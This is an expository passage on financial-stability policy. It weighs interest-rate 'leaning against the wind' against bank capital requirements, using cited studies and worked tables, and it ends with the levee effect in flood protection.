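Higher interest rates also affect the severity of a crisis through household debt. Martin Flodén compared OECD countries after 2007 and found that where household debt was lower by 1% of income, unemployment rose by 0.02 percentage points less over the next five years. The Riksbank estimated that a rate increase lowers the ratio of debt to income by up to 1.4 points. With a reduction of that size, a crisis would add about 4.97 points to unemployment instead of 5.

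To compare the costs and benefits, Svensson asks how much the expected loss changes for each point of interest rate, starting from a gap of zero. When the gap is zero, a tiny increase in it adds almost nothing to its square. When the gap is 5, each extra point adds about 10. At the margin, then, the whole cost of leaning comes from the crisis. With a 6% chance of crisis, Svensson's inputs give these values for the quarter in which each effect is largest:

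| Effect of a 1-point rate increase | Calculation | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is 0.5 points higher when a crisis comes | 10 × 6% × 0.5 | +0.30 |
| A crisis is 0.2 points less likely | 25 × 0.2% | −0.05 |
| A crisis adds 0.03 points less to unemployment | 10 × 6% × 0.03 | −0.02 |

The peaks come at different times, so Svensson adds up the effects over ten years. The cost far exceeds the benefit, even if he assumes that the drop in debt is permanent, so that the later rise in crisis risk never happens. He also thinks that the Riksbank's figure for the debt ratio is too favourable to the policy. Higher rates reduce people's incomes as well as their debts, and several studies have found that the ratio goes up.

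If the drop in debt is permanent, the effect on the probability of a crisis would have to be 6.4 times as large as estimated for the policy to break even, or the effect on severity about 20 times as large. Svensson expresses these gaps in standard errors, which measure how far an estimate might be off because of limited data. An error of more than two standard errors is unusual. For the policy to break even, the Riksbank's estimate of the effect on debt would have to be off by more than 5 standard errors, the Schularick and Taylor estimate by about 15, or Flodén's by about 43.

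These numbers are less decisive than they look, because a standard error covers chance variation in the data, not the possibility that the model is wrong. If interest rates affect crises through something other than debt, the error could be large without affecting these figures. The multiples of 6.4 and 20 are easier to interpret. The count of standard errors also depends heavily on the study used. Another estimate of how debt affects severity, by Òscar Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, is twice as large as Flodén's but much less precise, so it would have to be off by only 12 standard errors.

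Svensson finds that raising interest rates to prevent crises makes less sense when crises are more frequent, deeper or longer. When crises are more likely, one is more likely to hit while higher rates have weakened the economy. This harm grows along with the benefit from milder crises, and it was larger to begin with. The policy looks worse if the chance that a crisis starts rises from 3.2% to 4.2% a year, or if the damage rises from 5 percentage points of unemployment to 6. The benefit from preventing crises grows with the square of their size, so it would eventually outweigh the harm, but only if a crisis added more than about 32 percentage points to unemployment. He concludes that a country with a fragile financial system should use other tools, such as requiring banks to hold more capital.

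If a central bank could not affect crises at all, the best policy in Svensson's framework would be the opposite of leaning against the wind. The bank would keep unemployment 0.3 percentage points below the usual target, so that the economy entered any crisis in better shape. Svensson considers this difference too small to matter in practice.

### Objections and replies

Several economists replied that some leaning is worthwhile. Much of the disagreement concerns what a crisis does to an economy that is already weak. Svensson (2017), in *Leaning Against the Wind*, compares his own assumption with two others from the literature, using the same example:

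| Assumption about the crisis | Loss in a crisis with leaning | Extra loss from leaning | Best rate increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds 5 points to whatever unemployment was before | 30.25 | 5.25 | None |
| It takes the gap to 5 points, whatever it was before | 25 | 0 | 0.18 points |
| It adds a fixed loss of 25 | 25.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 points |

The second assumption is hard to defend, because it implies that a country with a gap of 6 points would be better off having a crisis. The third, which Svensson attributes to Gourio, Kashyap and Sim and to two BIS economists, Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, is more plausible. Some of the harm from a banking collapse, such as lost savings, may not depend on how many people were out of work beforehand. But the total harm probably depends on it at least in part, since a person who loses a job in a crisis will find it harder to get another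 if many others are already looking.

The choice matters less in practice than it might seem. The best rate increases in the table are smaller than the quarter-point steps in which central banks usually move, even though they assume the permanent drop in debt. Gourio and colleagues conclude that leaning may be attractive, depending on the severity of crises and other factors. According to Svensson, the best policy in their model lowers the yearly chance of a crisis from 2.06% to 1.99%, or from one crisis every 48.5 years to one every 50.3.

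Tobias Adrian and Nellie Liang instead argued that the result is "very sensitive to reasonable alternative assumptions" about the severity of a crisis, its probability, and how strongly interest rates affect that probability. Svensson's *How robust is the result...* (2017) examines these assumptions one by one.

Svensson agrees that the policy would break even by lowering unemployment in a crisis by 0.5 percentage points, because that would cancel the 0.5 points it added beforehand. But that reduction is about 17 times the one he gets from Flodén's estimate. Adrian and Liang also cited studies in which debt makes recessions much deeper. Svensson answers that some of these studies cover recessions in general, while the relevant effect is that of debt on a downturn once a financial crisis has begun.

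Adrian and Liang preferred to assume a crisis every 20 years rather than every 31, which strengthens Svensson's case for the reason given above. They also suggested that raising rates by 1 percentage point might lower the chance of a crisis by 1 percentage point. An effect that large would be enough, or nearly enough, to justify the increase, but it is again several times larger than the estimates Svensson uses.

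Finally, they suggested that low interest rates encourage banks to take more risk in ways that debt growth doesn't capture. Svensson points to a study of American bank loans that found such an effect, but a tiny one. Raising the rate by 1 percentage point changed the study's measure of risk by 3.6% of its standard deviation (its typical variation).

The BIS criticized Svensson for using debt growth to predict crises instead of a broader "financial cycle", for taking the severity of crises as given, and for studying a single rate increase instead of a consistent policy. Svensson replied that anyone can put a better predictor into his framework, that he had included an effect on severity in an appendix, and that he had also worked out the best policy. An outside review of BIS research partly supported him, finding the research "excessively focussed on building the case" for leaning against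 the wind.

Svensson's estimate of severity is based entirely on debt, so it would miss another possible benefit. A central bank that enters a crisis with a higher interest rate can cut it further, and so do more to limit the damage. In his example, the extra percentage point is gone after a year, so this would help only in a crisis that came very soon. It would help more if the bank kept its rate high for many years, but the extra unemployment would also last longer.

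### Whether higher rates prevent crises or trigger them

Both sides of this debate assumed that higher interest rates make crises less likely, if only slightly. Schularick and colleagues tested this assumption directly, without assuming that the effect works through debt.

Central banks raise rates when the economy is booming, and booms often end in crises anyway, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rate increase. The study therefore used countries with fixed exchange rates. If such a country lets money move freely across its borders, it has to follow the interest rate of the country to whose currency it is tied, since money would otherwise flow in or out. In December 1991, for example, Germany's central bank raised its rate to fight inflation after reunification. Sweden had to follow during a boom in Swedish credit and housing, although the German decision had nothing to do with Swedish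 conditions. Rate increases imported in this way are the closest thing to an experiment here, and the study had 98 credit booms that coincided with one. It used only the part of each foreign rate change that past economic data could not predict.

They found that raising rates by 1 percentage point during a credit boom increases the annual chance of a crisis from 4.8% to around 10%. When house or share prices are also booming, the chance rises by 6 to 8 percentage points for up to two years. Raising rates in the first year of a boom may do less harm than raising them later, but they found no sign that it lowers the risk of a crisis. In their main results, the only significant reduction in risk comes four years after the rate increase, and only in booms that involve both credit and shares.

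Schularick and colleagues also looked at how severe the crises were, since causing a small crisis early might be worthwhile if it prevented a larger one. Economic output fell to about 8% below trend after a crisis, whether or not the central bank had leaned against the wind. In booms that involved both credit and housing, crises that followed a year of leaning against the wind looked somewhat milder, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

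Output was measured from the year the crisis began, so if higher interest rates had already weakened the economy by then, the same 8% fall started from a lower point. That fits Svensson's assumption better than the idea that output ends at the same level in every crisis. The policy also had no visible benefit to offset its economic cost, since crises became more likely and the fall in output was no smaller.

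These results apply to surprise interest rate increases that countries imported from abroad. Schularick and colleagues note that they did not test a rule under which a central bank always responds to booms and everyone expects it to. Households and banks might borrow less from the start under such a rule. But the central bank would have to convince people that it would follow the rule, and its first few rate increases would look much like the surprise increases in the study.

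The most recent evidence suggests that the harm depends on how interest rates moved earlier. Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, studied 17 countries over 150 years and sorted each eight-year period by whether rates rose or fell over the first five years and over the last three.

| Path of interest rates | Banking crisis within three years | Deep crisis within three years |
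|---|---|---|
| Down, then up | 18% | 12% |
| Up, then up again | 9% | 4% |
| Up, then down | 6% | 2% |
| Down, then down again | 6% | 3% |
| All periods | 10% | 5% |

Using the same approach of imported rate changes, they estimate that a 1-percentage-point increase over three years adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a crisis if rates had been falling for the previous five years. They find no such increase in risk without those earlier cuts. Long periods of falling rates tend to produce booms in credit and asset prices, in which banks lend to riskier borrowers. When rates then rise, asset prices drop and the borrowers default. In Spanish loan-level records from 1995 to 2008, rate increases after a long period of cuts led to more defaults, and the effect was strongest for loans from weak banks to property and construction firms.

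A financial crisis is much more likely to follow when interest rates are cut and then raised during a boom. In those cases, the chance of a crisis within three years was 36%. With only a boom or only the rate changes, it was about 10%, the same as usual.

In the table, about two thirds of the crises that followed a fall and then a rise in rates were deep, compared with half or fewer on the other paths. This does not prove that raising rates made those crises worse, because a long period of low rates may instead have built up a larger boom, with more to lose when it ended.

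Jiménez and colleagues leave open whether a central bank could do better by cutting rates less, which would also be leaning against the wind, but years earlier. If this prevented the boom, it might prevent the crisis, and the countries whose rates rose in both periods had slightly fewer crises than average. But it could do much more harm, because unemployment would stay above normal for years instead of a few quarters, and a crisis from some other cause could start at any point in those years.

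### Why a cautious person may refuse to pay for safety

Svensson's second cost has a counterpart in the theory of insurance. Suppose someone with wealth of 100 faces a possible loss of 50 and can pay 5 for self-protection, which makes the loss less likely but no smaller. If the loss happens anyway, the person ends up with 45 instead of 50, so self-protection makes the worst case worse.

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985) that more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance but not always more self-protection. Self-insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, where a risk-averse person values it most, while self-protection leaves them with less money in both.

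Suppose paying 5 lowers the chance of the loss from 20% to 8%. We can compare paying and not paying by finding the certain amount of wealth that would be as good as each. The coefficient of risk aversion here is the same kind that Jones used for consumption, and a value of zero means risk-neutral.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Value of going without | Value of paying for protection |
|---|---|---|
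| 0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| 5 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| 10 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

At first, more risk aversion makes the measure more attractive, because the person cares more about avoiding the bad outcome. At a coefficient of 10, the person refuses it, because the drop from 50 to 45 in the bad outcome matters more to them than cutting its probability by more than half. A coefficient of 10 is extreme, and most people would take the measure. When the loss is more likely, a much lower coefficient is enough to make someone refuse. If the payment lowers the chance of the loss from 60% to 48%, a risk-neutral person gains 1 on average, but someone with a coefficient of 2 refuses.

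For measures that reduce both the probability and the size of a loss, Lee's 1998 article gives a condition under which this reversal cannot happen. If each extra pound spent reduces the loss by more than a pound, more risk-averse people will spend more, because spending makes the worst case both less likely and less bad. In the example, the condition would hold if the payment of 5 reduced the loss by 6, from 50 to 44. The worst outcome would then be 51 instead of 50, and the person with a coefficient of 10 would value having the protection at 67.2 and going without it at 59.7. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a measure that fails it may still appeal more to more risk-averse people, as the first three rows of the table show.

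Leaning against the wind is a mixed measure of this kind, and it falls far short of Lee's condition. It raises unemployment by 0.5 percentage points before the crisis, so it would have to make the crisis more than 0.5 points milder to improve the worst case. Svensson estimates that it makes the crisis 0.03 points milder. Adrian and Liang also needed a reduction of 0.5 points for the policy to break even.

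His squared loss is a form of risk aversion, because it gives extra weight to high unemployment. Without the square, leaning could never be worthwhile in his example at a 6% chance of crisis. The policy adds 0.5 points to unemployment, while eliminating crises altogether would lower expected unemployment by only 0.3 points (6% of 5). With the square, leaning is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a crisis below 4.2%. If the loss is the eighth power of the gap, which puts far more weight on the worst case, the chance has to fall below 2.8%. A government that is especially afraid of a deep crisis therefore needs stronger evidence that higher rates prevent one, because it gives more weight to the extra half point of unemployment if a crisis happens anyway.

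## Requiring banks to hold more capital

Svensson advised a country with a fragile financial system to leave interest rates alone and make its banks hold more capital. Like higher interest rates, a capital requirement costs something every year, but it leaves banks stronger when a crisis begins. It can therefore reduce the severity of the worst case, which higher interest rates increase.

### How capital absorbs losses

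Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, who bear the first losses. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 2, the shareholders lose 2 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the bank cannot repay its depositors in full. The bank has lent out its capital along with the deposits, although people often describe capital as money that banks set aside.

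A bank with little capital can do damage long before it fails. Suppose regulators require capital of at least 8% of loans, and a bank with capital of 8 and loans of 100 loses 2 on its loans. It now has capital of 6 and loans of 98. Few investors will buy new shares during a crisis, so to get back to 8% the bank has to cut its loans to 75, mostly by refusing to renew them. A bank with the same loans but capital of 10 would have 8 left after the loss and could keep lending.

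When many banks cut lending at once, sound businesses lose their credit, and those that fail cause further losses for the banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) names this as a major reason the 2008 crisis was so severe. British banks had much more capital during the Covid pandemic than in 2008, and they kept lending to businesses and let homeowners postpone mortgage payments.

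Regulators usually measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. The percentages below are therefore higher than they would be as a share of all of a bank's assets. Large British banks' capital is only about 5.3% of their total assets, excluding what they keep at central banks.

### Dearer loans

Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors because they take more risk, so a bank with more capital has more expensive funding. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published the best-known estimate of the economic effect in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010). It used the accounts of 6,660 banks in 13 countries, whose shareholders had earned an average of 14.8% a year, to calculate how much more a typical bank would have to charge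 borrowers to keep paying that return after replacing some of its debt with capital. Each extra percentage point of capital raised the interest rate on loans by 0.13 percentage points. More expensive loans reduce investment, and in the median of 13 economic models, each extra point of capital permanently lowered GDP by 0.09%.

The Committee thought this figure was close to an upper bound. The loans are no riskier than before, but more shareholder money funds them, so each pound of that money is safer and shareholders should accept a lower return. If they accept 10%, loan rates rise by only 0.07 percentage points. Banks could also absorb the cost of a one-point increase in their capital ratio by cutting operating expenses by 3.5%. But the figure covers only the long run, and banks that have to raise their ratios quickly may ration credit in the meantime.

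### The Basel Committee's optimum

The Committee used two lists of banking crises since 1985, one with 24 crises and the other with 34. Together they imply that any one country has about a 4.5% chance of a crisis each year, or one crisis every 20 to 25 years.

The cost of a crisis depends mostly on whether the economy returns to its pre-crisis growth path. The median cumulative loss is 19% of a year's GDP in studies that assume it does, and 158% in studies that allow for permanent damage. Across all comparable studies the median is 63%, which equals the total loss if GDP stays 3% lower forever and future losses are discounted at 5% a year (21 times 3%).

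The Committee estimated how capital affects the chance of a crisis by averaging the results of several kinds of model. Some compared past crises statistically. Some treated the banking system as a portfolio of banks, each of which fails if its losses exceed its capital. Others simulated the effect of an economic shock on the banks. The table shows the results assuming no change in the rules on liquidity (how easily banks can raise cash). The starting point of 7% was roughly the historical average.

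| Capital ratio | Chance of a crisis per year | Annual cost (% of GDP) | Net benefit if a crisis costs 19% of GDP | Net benefit if it costs 63% | Net benefit if it costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 3.87 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.87 | 5.23 |
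| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

Each additional percentage point of capital costs the same but prevents fewer crises than the last. If a crisis costs 63% of GDP, the middle estimate, going from 12% to 13% adds 0.11% of GDP in benefits, just above the cost of 0.09%, while the next point adds only 0.08%. The best ratio is then 13%. It is 10% if the economy recovers fully after a crisis, and at least 15% if the damage is large and permanent. The best ratio therefore depends heavily on how severe a crisis is, even though the Committee assumed that more capital does not make crises milder.

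The Committee doubted its assumption that higher capital has no effect on the severity of crises. Banks with more capital should be better able to withstand the failure of others, and in the Committee's data, crises did less damage where banks had started with more capital. But the data covered only ten crises, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, and nobody had published research on the question. The Committee chose to be cautious and attributed the whole benefit of capital to making crises less likely.

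### The British benchmark

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee makes a similar calculation for Britain, using the framework in *Measuring the macroeconomic costs and benefits of higher UK bank capital requirements* (Brooke, Bush and colleagues, 2015). The committee set a benchmark of 14% in 2015, confirmed it in 2019 and lowered it to 13% in December 2025. The match with the Basel figure is a coincidence, since the two use different definitions of capital. The British 13% is an underlying optimum of 11% plus 2 percentage points for risks that the official weights miss. The Bank attributes the reduction to better measurement of risk, safer assets and the smaller role that some large banks now play in the system.

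Britain's calculation explicitly includes a reduction in severity, but most of that reduction comes from the country's resolution regime rather than from capital requirements. The authorities have built this regime since 2008. It is a set of powers and preparations that let them keep a failing bank's essential services running while its investors take the losses. *A macroprudential approach to bank capital serving the real economy*, a 2016 Bank of England speech, put the cost of a typical past crisis at around 75% of GDP. The Bank estimates that the cost is just under 50% of GDP with resolution in place.

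The Financial Policy Committee judged that resolution makes crises both less likely and less costly, so it lowered its benchmark for bank capital by about 5 percentage points, a reduction equivalent to £95 billion in 2015. The decision rule predicts this substitution, because preventing a crisis is worth less when the crisis would do less harm.

The Bank estimates that today's capital requirements are worth around £15 billion a year, or more than £500 per household, compared with the capital banks held before 2008. That is roughly 0.5% of GDP, which equals the expected gain from removing a 1% annual chance of a crisis if a crisis costs half of GDP.

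The Bank's staff have found 14 studies of the best capital ratio since 2015, and all of them support a level at or above the benchmark. Their estimates vary widely, from about 9% to 60%.

### The record since 1870

The Basel Committee had ten crises in which to study severity. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) assembled bank balance sheets for 17 countries going back to 1870. It found no association between higher capital and a lower risk of a banking crisis. But after a crisis, economies whose banks had more capital recovered faster, because lending resumed more readily.

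The first finding contradicts the table above, in which three extra points of capital prevent more than two thirds of crises. Richter, Schularick and Taylor's *Bank Capital Redux* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reports the same result for the years since the Second World War as well as for the whole period, and both within countries and between them. Measures of liquidity, such as how much a bank lends for each pound of deposits, did signal danger, although they added little predictive power. That makes some sense, because a bank can fail when the people who fund it all want their money at once, and it can't pay them with capital it has already lent out.

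The historical record does not prove that capital fails to prevent crises. Investors and regulators may insist on more capital where they see banks taking risks, and those risks would then mask the protection the capital provides. A requirement that applies to every bank could also have different effects from capital that banks chose to hold. Still, the portfolio models in the Basel study are weak evidence against the historical record, because they are more or less built so that capital prevents bank failures.

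The link between higher capital and faster recovery is also a correlation. Countries with well-capitalised banks may also have had healthier public finances or smaller booms beforehand. Selection is a less likely explanation here than for the drainage channel, which raised the average damage per flood by preventing only small floods. If capital does not change how often crises happen, it probably isn't filtering out the mild or the severe ones.

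### If capital only makes crises milder

Suppose the historical study is right and more capital doesn't change the chance of a crisis, which stays at 4.6% a year. An extra point of capital then breaks even if it lowers the cost of a crisis from 63% of GDP to about 61%, because a 4.6% chance of saving 2% of GDP is worth roughly the 0.09% that the point costs. Raising capital from 7% to 13% would have to lower the cost of a crisis to about 51% of GDP to break even.

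Requiring more capital could be worthwhile even if it never prevented a crisis, provided it made recovery somewhat faster. To use round numbers, if GDP falls 10% below its trend and closes the gap steadily over eight years, the total loss is about 40% of a year's GDP, ignoring discounting. If it closes the gap in six years, the loss is 30%. With a 4.6% chance of a crisis each year, that 10-point reduction is worth 0.46% of GDP a year, enough to cover the cost of five extra percentage points of capital.

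The same saving would be worth only 0.05% of GDP a year if the Basel table were right and 13% capital cut the chance of a crisis to 0.5%. If capital turns out to prevent few crises, there will be more crises in which it can limit the damage, so the case for requiring more of it is more robust than a calculation based on either effect alone would suggest.

Someone who judged a new capital rule by counting crises before and after it would find no improvement and might call the rule a failure, even though the benefit came in the years after each crisis. A country that expects frequent crises should want its banks to hold more capital, whereas Svensson found that frequent crises weaken the case for higher interest rates.

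Risk aversion also strengthens the case. The Basel Committee notes that a risk-averse society would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a crisis, but it left this out of its figures. Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed that risk aversion favours limiting the loss, though it does not always favour pure prevention. In the example above, five extra points of capital cost 0.45% of GDP in the year a crisis begins and reduce the cost of that crisis by 10% of GDP, so the bad year is better with the extra capital than without it.

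### Two ways to measure the danger

The analysis so far has used expected losses, which give equal weight to probability and severity. Banks and their regulators often use other measures of risk, and some can make a reduction in severity look worthless.

Value-at-Risk at the 99% confidence level is the loss that a bank or country will not exceed in 99% of years. Tail Value-at-Risk is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. The table gives both measures for a crisis that costs 63% of GDP and for a milder one that costs 50%.

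| Chance of a crisis | Cost of a crisis (% of GDP) | Expected loss | Value-at-Risk (99%) | Tail Value-at-Risk (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 63 | 2.9 | 63 | 63 |
| 3.0% | 63 | 1.9 | 63 | 63 |
| 4.6% | 50 | 2.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 63 | 0.3 | 0 | 31.5 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 25 |

While the chance of a crisis is above 1%, Value-at-Risk equals the full cost of one, so lowering the chance from 4.6% to 3% doesn't change it. Once the chance is down to 1%, Value-at-Risk drops to zero, and making the crisis milder can't reduce it further. Chong proves that the best plan under this measure is always to do nothing, reduce the probability exactly to the threshold, or reduce only the size of the loss. It is never best to reduce both, even if doing so together would be cheaper than doing each separately. At a confidence level of 95%, Value-at-Risk would be zero for the risk in the first row,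 because a crisis with a 4.6% chance falls outside the 95% of years that the measure covers.

Tail Value-at-Risk also does not depend on the probability of the loss, p, while p is above the threshold τ (here 1%). Below the threshold, the measure equals pL/τ, where L is the size of the loss. Both p and L then affect the measure, so a plan that reduces both can be the best one.

Whether prevention and loss reduction are then substitutes or complements depends on the sum δ + 1/τ, where δ is the term in Chong's cost function for how each effort affects the cost of the other. If the sum is positive, more prevention goes with less loss reduction. If the two efforts lower each other's cost enough to make the sum negative, it is better to increase both together. A higher confidence level means a smaller τ, which raises the sum and moves the two towards being substitutes. Chong also shows that there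 can be several equally good combinations, some far apart, so a planner who improves a policy in small steps may settle on a poor one.

British rules contain a threshold of this kind. For most of the risks that the standard weights miss, regulators aim to give each bank a 99.9% chance of surviving a year's losses. That target is the same whether the bank's failure in the other 0.1% of cases would be an orderly closure or a collapse that causes other banks to fail. The resolution regime exists because regulators care about this difference, but a bank that aimed only at the target would have no motive to prepare for its own failure.

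### Buffers that banks won't use

Capital limits the damage from a crisis only if banks let it run down. Suppose the bank with capital of 10 faces a requirement of 10%, with a hard minimum of 8% and a buffer of 2% for bad times. After a loss of 2, it has capital of 8 and loans of 98, and the rules allow it to keep operating. If it refuses to use the buffer, it has to cut its loans to 80, which is nearly as large a cut as the weaker bank made. The country then gets little benefit in the crisis from the extra capital it paid for every year.

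Banks seem to behave this way. The Bank of England reports that banks were reluctant during the pandemic to use buffers that regulators had not formally released. They feared how investors and rating agencies would react, and using some buffers automatically restricts the dividends and bonuses a bank can pay. Partly for these reasons, large British banks also hold about £37 billion more than the rules require, which adds to the cost of the policy.

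Regulators can partly overcome this reluctance by lowering the requirement. Britain's countercyclical buffer is normally 2%. The Financial Policy Committee cut it to zero after the Brexit referendum in 2016 and again in 2020, and the second cut helped to sustain lending. The Committee can also raise the buffer during a boom, but a rise normally takes a year to come into force. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007, and many of the warning signs appeared only from 2004. The Committee therefore raised the normal level from 1% to 2% in 2019, so that it would have less to add in a boom.

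A bank that has absorbed a large loss has less capital for the next one until it rebuilds that capital out of profits, whereas raised wiring protects a house just as well in a second flood. If a second shock comes within a year or two, the loss may be close to what it would have been without the policy. Rebuilding too quickly would force the bank to cut the lending that the buffer was meant to protect.

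### Lending outside the banks

Stricter rules for banks can also move risk to firms that the rules don't cover. The Basel Committee lists this as one reason its estimate of the benefits may be too high. It notes that the annual cost is lower if other lenders step in, since borrowers then have an alternative to more expensive bank loans. A bank can respond to a higher capital requirement by making riskier loans whose added risk regulators' risk weights don't capture, so that a given shock causes larger losses.

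In Britain, bonds and non-bank lenders supplied an average of 43% of companies' debt between 2003 and 2007, and more than 55% by 2015. Capital rules are only one possible reason for the increase, and the share has been fairly stable since. This shift away from bank lending need not make a crisis worse. Many investment funds pass losses straight on to their investors, who were never promised a fixed sum and so have less reason than bank depositors to rush to withdraw their money. But British banks have also been lending more to non-bank lenders, and they hold little capital against much of that lending because its official risk weights are low. If the non-bank lenders cannot repay in a crisis, the banks bear part of the loss.

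## Flood levees and wildfire suppression

Much of the benefit of bank capital comes after a crisis has begun, whereas levees and firefighting mostly work earlier, by stopping a flood or fire before it does much harm. But they stop ordinary floods and fires far more reliably than extreme ones, and over the years they can leave more houses or more fuel in the path of the events they fail to stop.

### How a levee can make a flood worse

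A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the land beside it. Engineers design it for a flood of a certain size, such as the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A larger flood flows over the top, and a smaller flood can breach a neglected levee. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) point out in *Levees* that the damage may then match or exceed what the same flood would have done without the levee.

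The geographer Gilbert White explained in 1945 how levees can make a flood more damaging. People build on protected land because it seldom floods, and after enough years without a flood, residents stop preparing. When a flood does get past the levee, it reaches more property and people are less prepared. Researchers call this the levee effect, or the safe development paradox when they include measures such as insurance and building codes. *The safe development paradox* (2020), which simulates flood risk in the European Union, notes that models of future flood damage generally leave this effect out.

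A hypothetical valley has 500 houses on low ground and adds 100 a decade, so it will have 900 in forty years. Each year there is an 8% chance of a small flood, which costs 1 unit per house, and a 2% chance of a large one, which costs 6. A levee would stop all the small floods and none of the large ones. It would also speed up building by half, so there would be 1,100 houses after forty years.

| After forty years | Small flood | Large flood | Average loss per flood | Expected loss per year |
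|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee, 900 houses | 900 | 5,400 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Levee, still 900 houses | 0 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 108 |
| Levee, 1,100 houses | 0 | 6,600 | 6,600 | 132 |

The average loss per flood rises by 4,800. Of that, 3,600 is the selection effect, since only large floods are left. The other 1,200 is the true severity effect, the extra damage a large flood does because 200 more houses are in its path. Those houses add 24 a year to the expected damage, which cancels a third of the 72 a year that the levee saves by stopping small floods. The levee would raise the expected damage only if more than 1,500 houses stood behind it, or if residents were so unprepared that the loss per house in a large flood rose from 6 to more than 8.2.

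### How much building a levee attracts

The speed-up of one half is close to the estimate in *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house-building by more than 50%. Georgic and Klaiber compared the change in building after a levee went up with the change over the same period in places without one. The effect lasted for decades but shrank over time, so assuming forty years at the full rate is probably too pessimistic.

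Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, used a national database of levees and decades of annual land-cover maps to measure how fast towns spread before and after levees were built. Urban growth on the protected land sped up by 62%. It also sped up by 29% in the surrounding counties, so some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway. If growth on the protected land would otherwise have sped up only as much as in the surrounding county, the levees made it about a quarter faster than it would have been without them.

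Since the late 1970s, however, the effect has weakened and then reversed. Ding and colleagues attribute this to laws that restrict building on floodplains. Some floodplains were also fully developed before their levees were built, which would limit later growth even without those laws.

Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied the levees that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936, the largest programme of its kind in American history. They used eight decades of census data to compare neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the protected areas. House prices rose behind the levees, but whether population density rose or fell depended on how they set up the comparison. Higher prices don't show whether a flood would do more damage, because much of a house's price is for the land, which is still there after a flood.

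Most researchers who look for the levee effect report finding it. Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies and judged that 69.6% gave conclusive evidence of the effect, while 5.4% (three studies) found it absent or mitigated. In Brisbane, for example, people living below a dam remembered earlier floods and kept taking precautions. But these percentages don't measure the size of the effect, and researchers who look for it may be more likely to publish when they find it.

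The review also applies its own standard of proof inconsistently. Fusinato and colleagues argue that more building behind a levee cannot by itself confirm the effect, because the newcomers may be well prepared. Yet 42.9% of the studies looked only at exposure, and 69.6% counted as conclusive. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least seven studies must have counted as conclusive without any evidence on preparation.

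Counting houses avoids the selection effect, because the count doesn't depend on which floods occurred. It gives one component of a true severity effect, but not the loss itself. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, an account of the project by Ding's team, acknowledges that a better definition of the levee effect would eventually include risk as well as urban growth.

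### Less insurance and deeper trouble

Vinnakota and Ziff measured one kind of preparation, flood insurance. Their main sample covers 165 American levees with known construction dates, and households bought 20% less insurance after a levee was built. This could be complacency or a sensible response, since insurance is worth less to someone whose house floods less often. Owners who drop it have less money for repairs after a flood, which may matter a great deal if half the street has done the same.

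The clearest evidence that a levee can make things worse on balance comes from the Mississippi River. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, levees in one district there prevent $51 million of flood damage a year but raise the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. Selection can't explain the increased risk, because keeping out small floods can only lower a home's expected damage. Some other harm must outweigh the benefit of keeping those floods out, and UC Davis points to the lasting damage when water overtops or breaks through a levee and spills across the floodplain.

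Levees can also shift flooding to other areas. In *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, Bradt and Aldy (2025) used repeat property sales to estimate that home values rise by 3% to 4% behind a levee and fall by 1% to 5% in nearby areas where it increases the flood risk. A town that counted only the damage on its own side of the river would overstate the levee's overall benefit.

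### Building limits and insurance rules

Governments can keep the loss from growing by restricting what people build. The United States does this through the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress set up in 1968. Its maps mark high-risk flood zones, where builders must raise the lowest floor of a new house above the expected flood level and many owners with mortgages must buy insurance. In *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, Ostriker and Russo (2022) studied these rules in Florida using the program's first maps. Those maps were crude, so the land just inside a boundary was much like the land just outside it, and later differences between the two are probably due to the rules.

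Land just inside the boundary has 9% less development, and the rules raised the share of new houses with elevated floors by 27 percentage points. Ostriker and Russo put these results into a model of the housing market and estimate that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of the reduction comes from people building on safer land, and the rest from raised houses. Both effects reduce severity, because the rules don't change the river's behavior.

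Raising a house adds about 25% to the cost of building it, though, and buyers would pay 23% more for an equivalent house outside the regulated area. Ostriker and Russo estimate that the policy achieves at best a tenth of the possible gain in welfare, even though it reduces damage by about the right amount overall. It forces people to raise houses in fairly safe places and still allows too many houses to be built in the most dangerous places. A tax matched to each house's flood risk would do much better, with a gain of more than $2,700 per new house.

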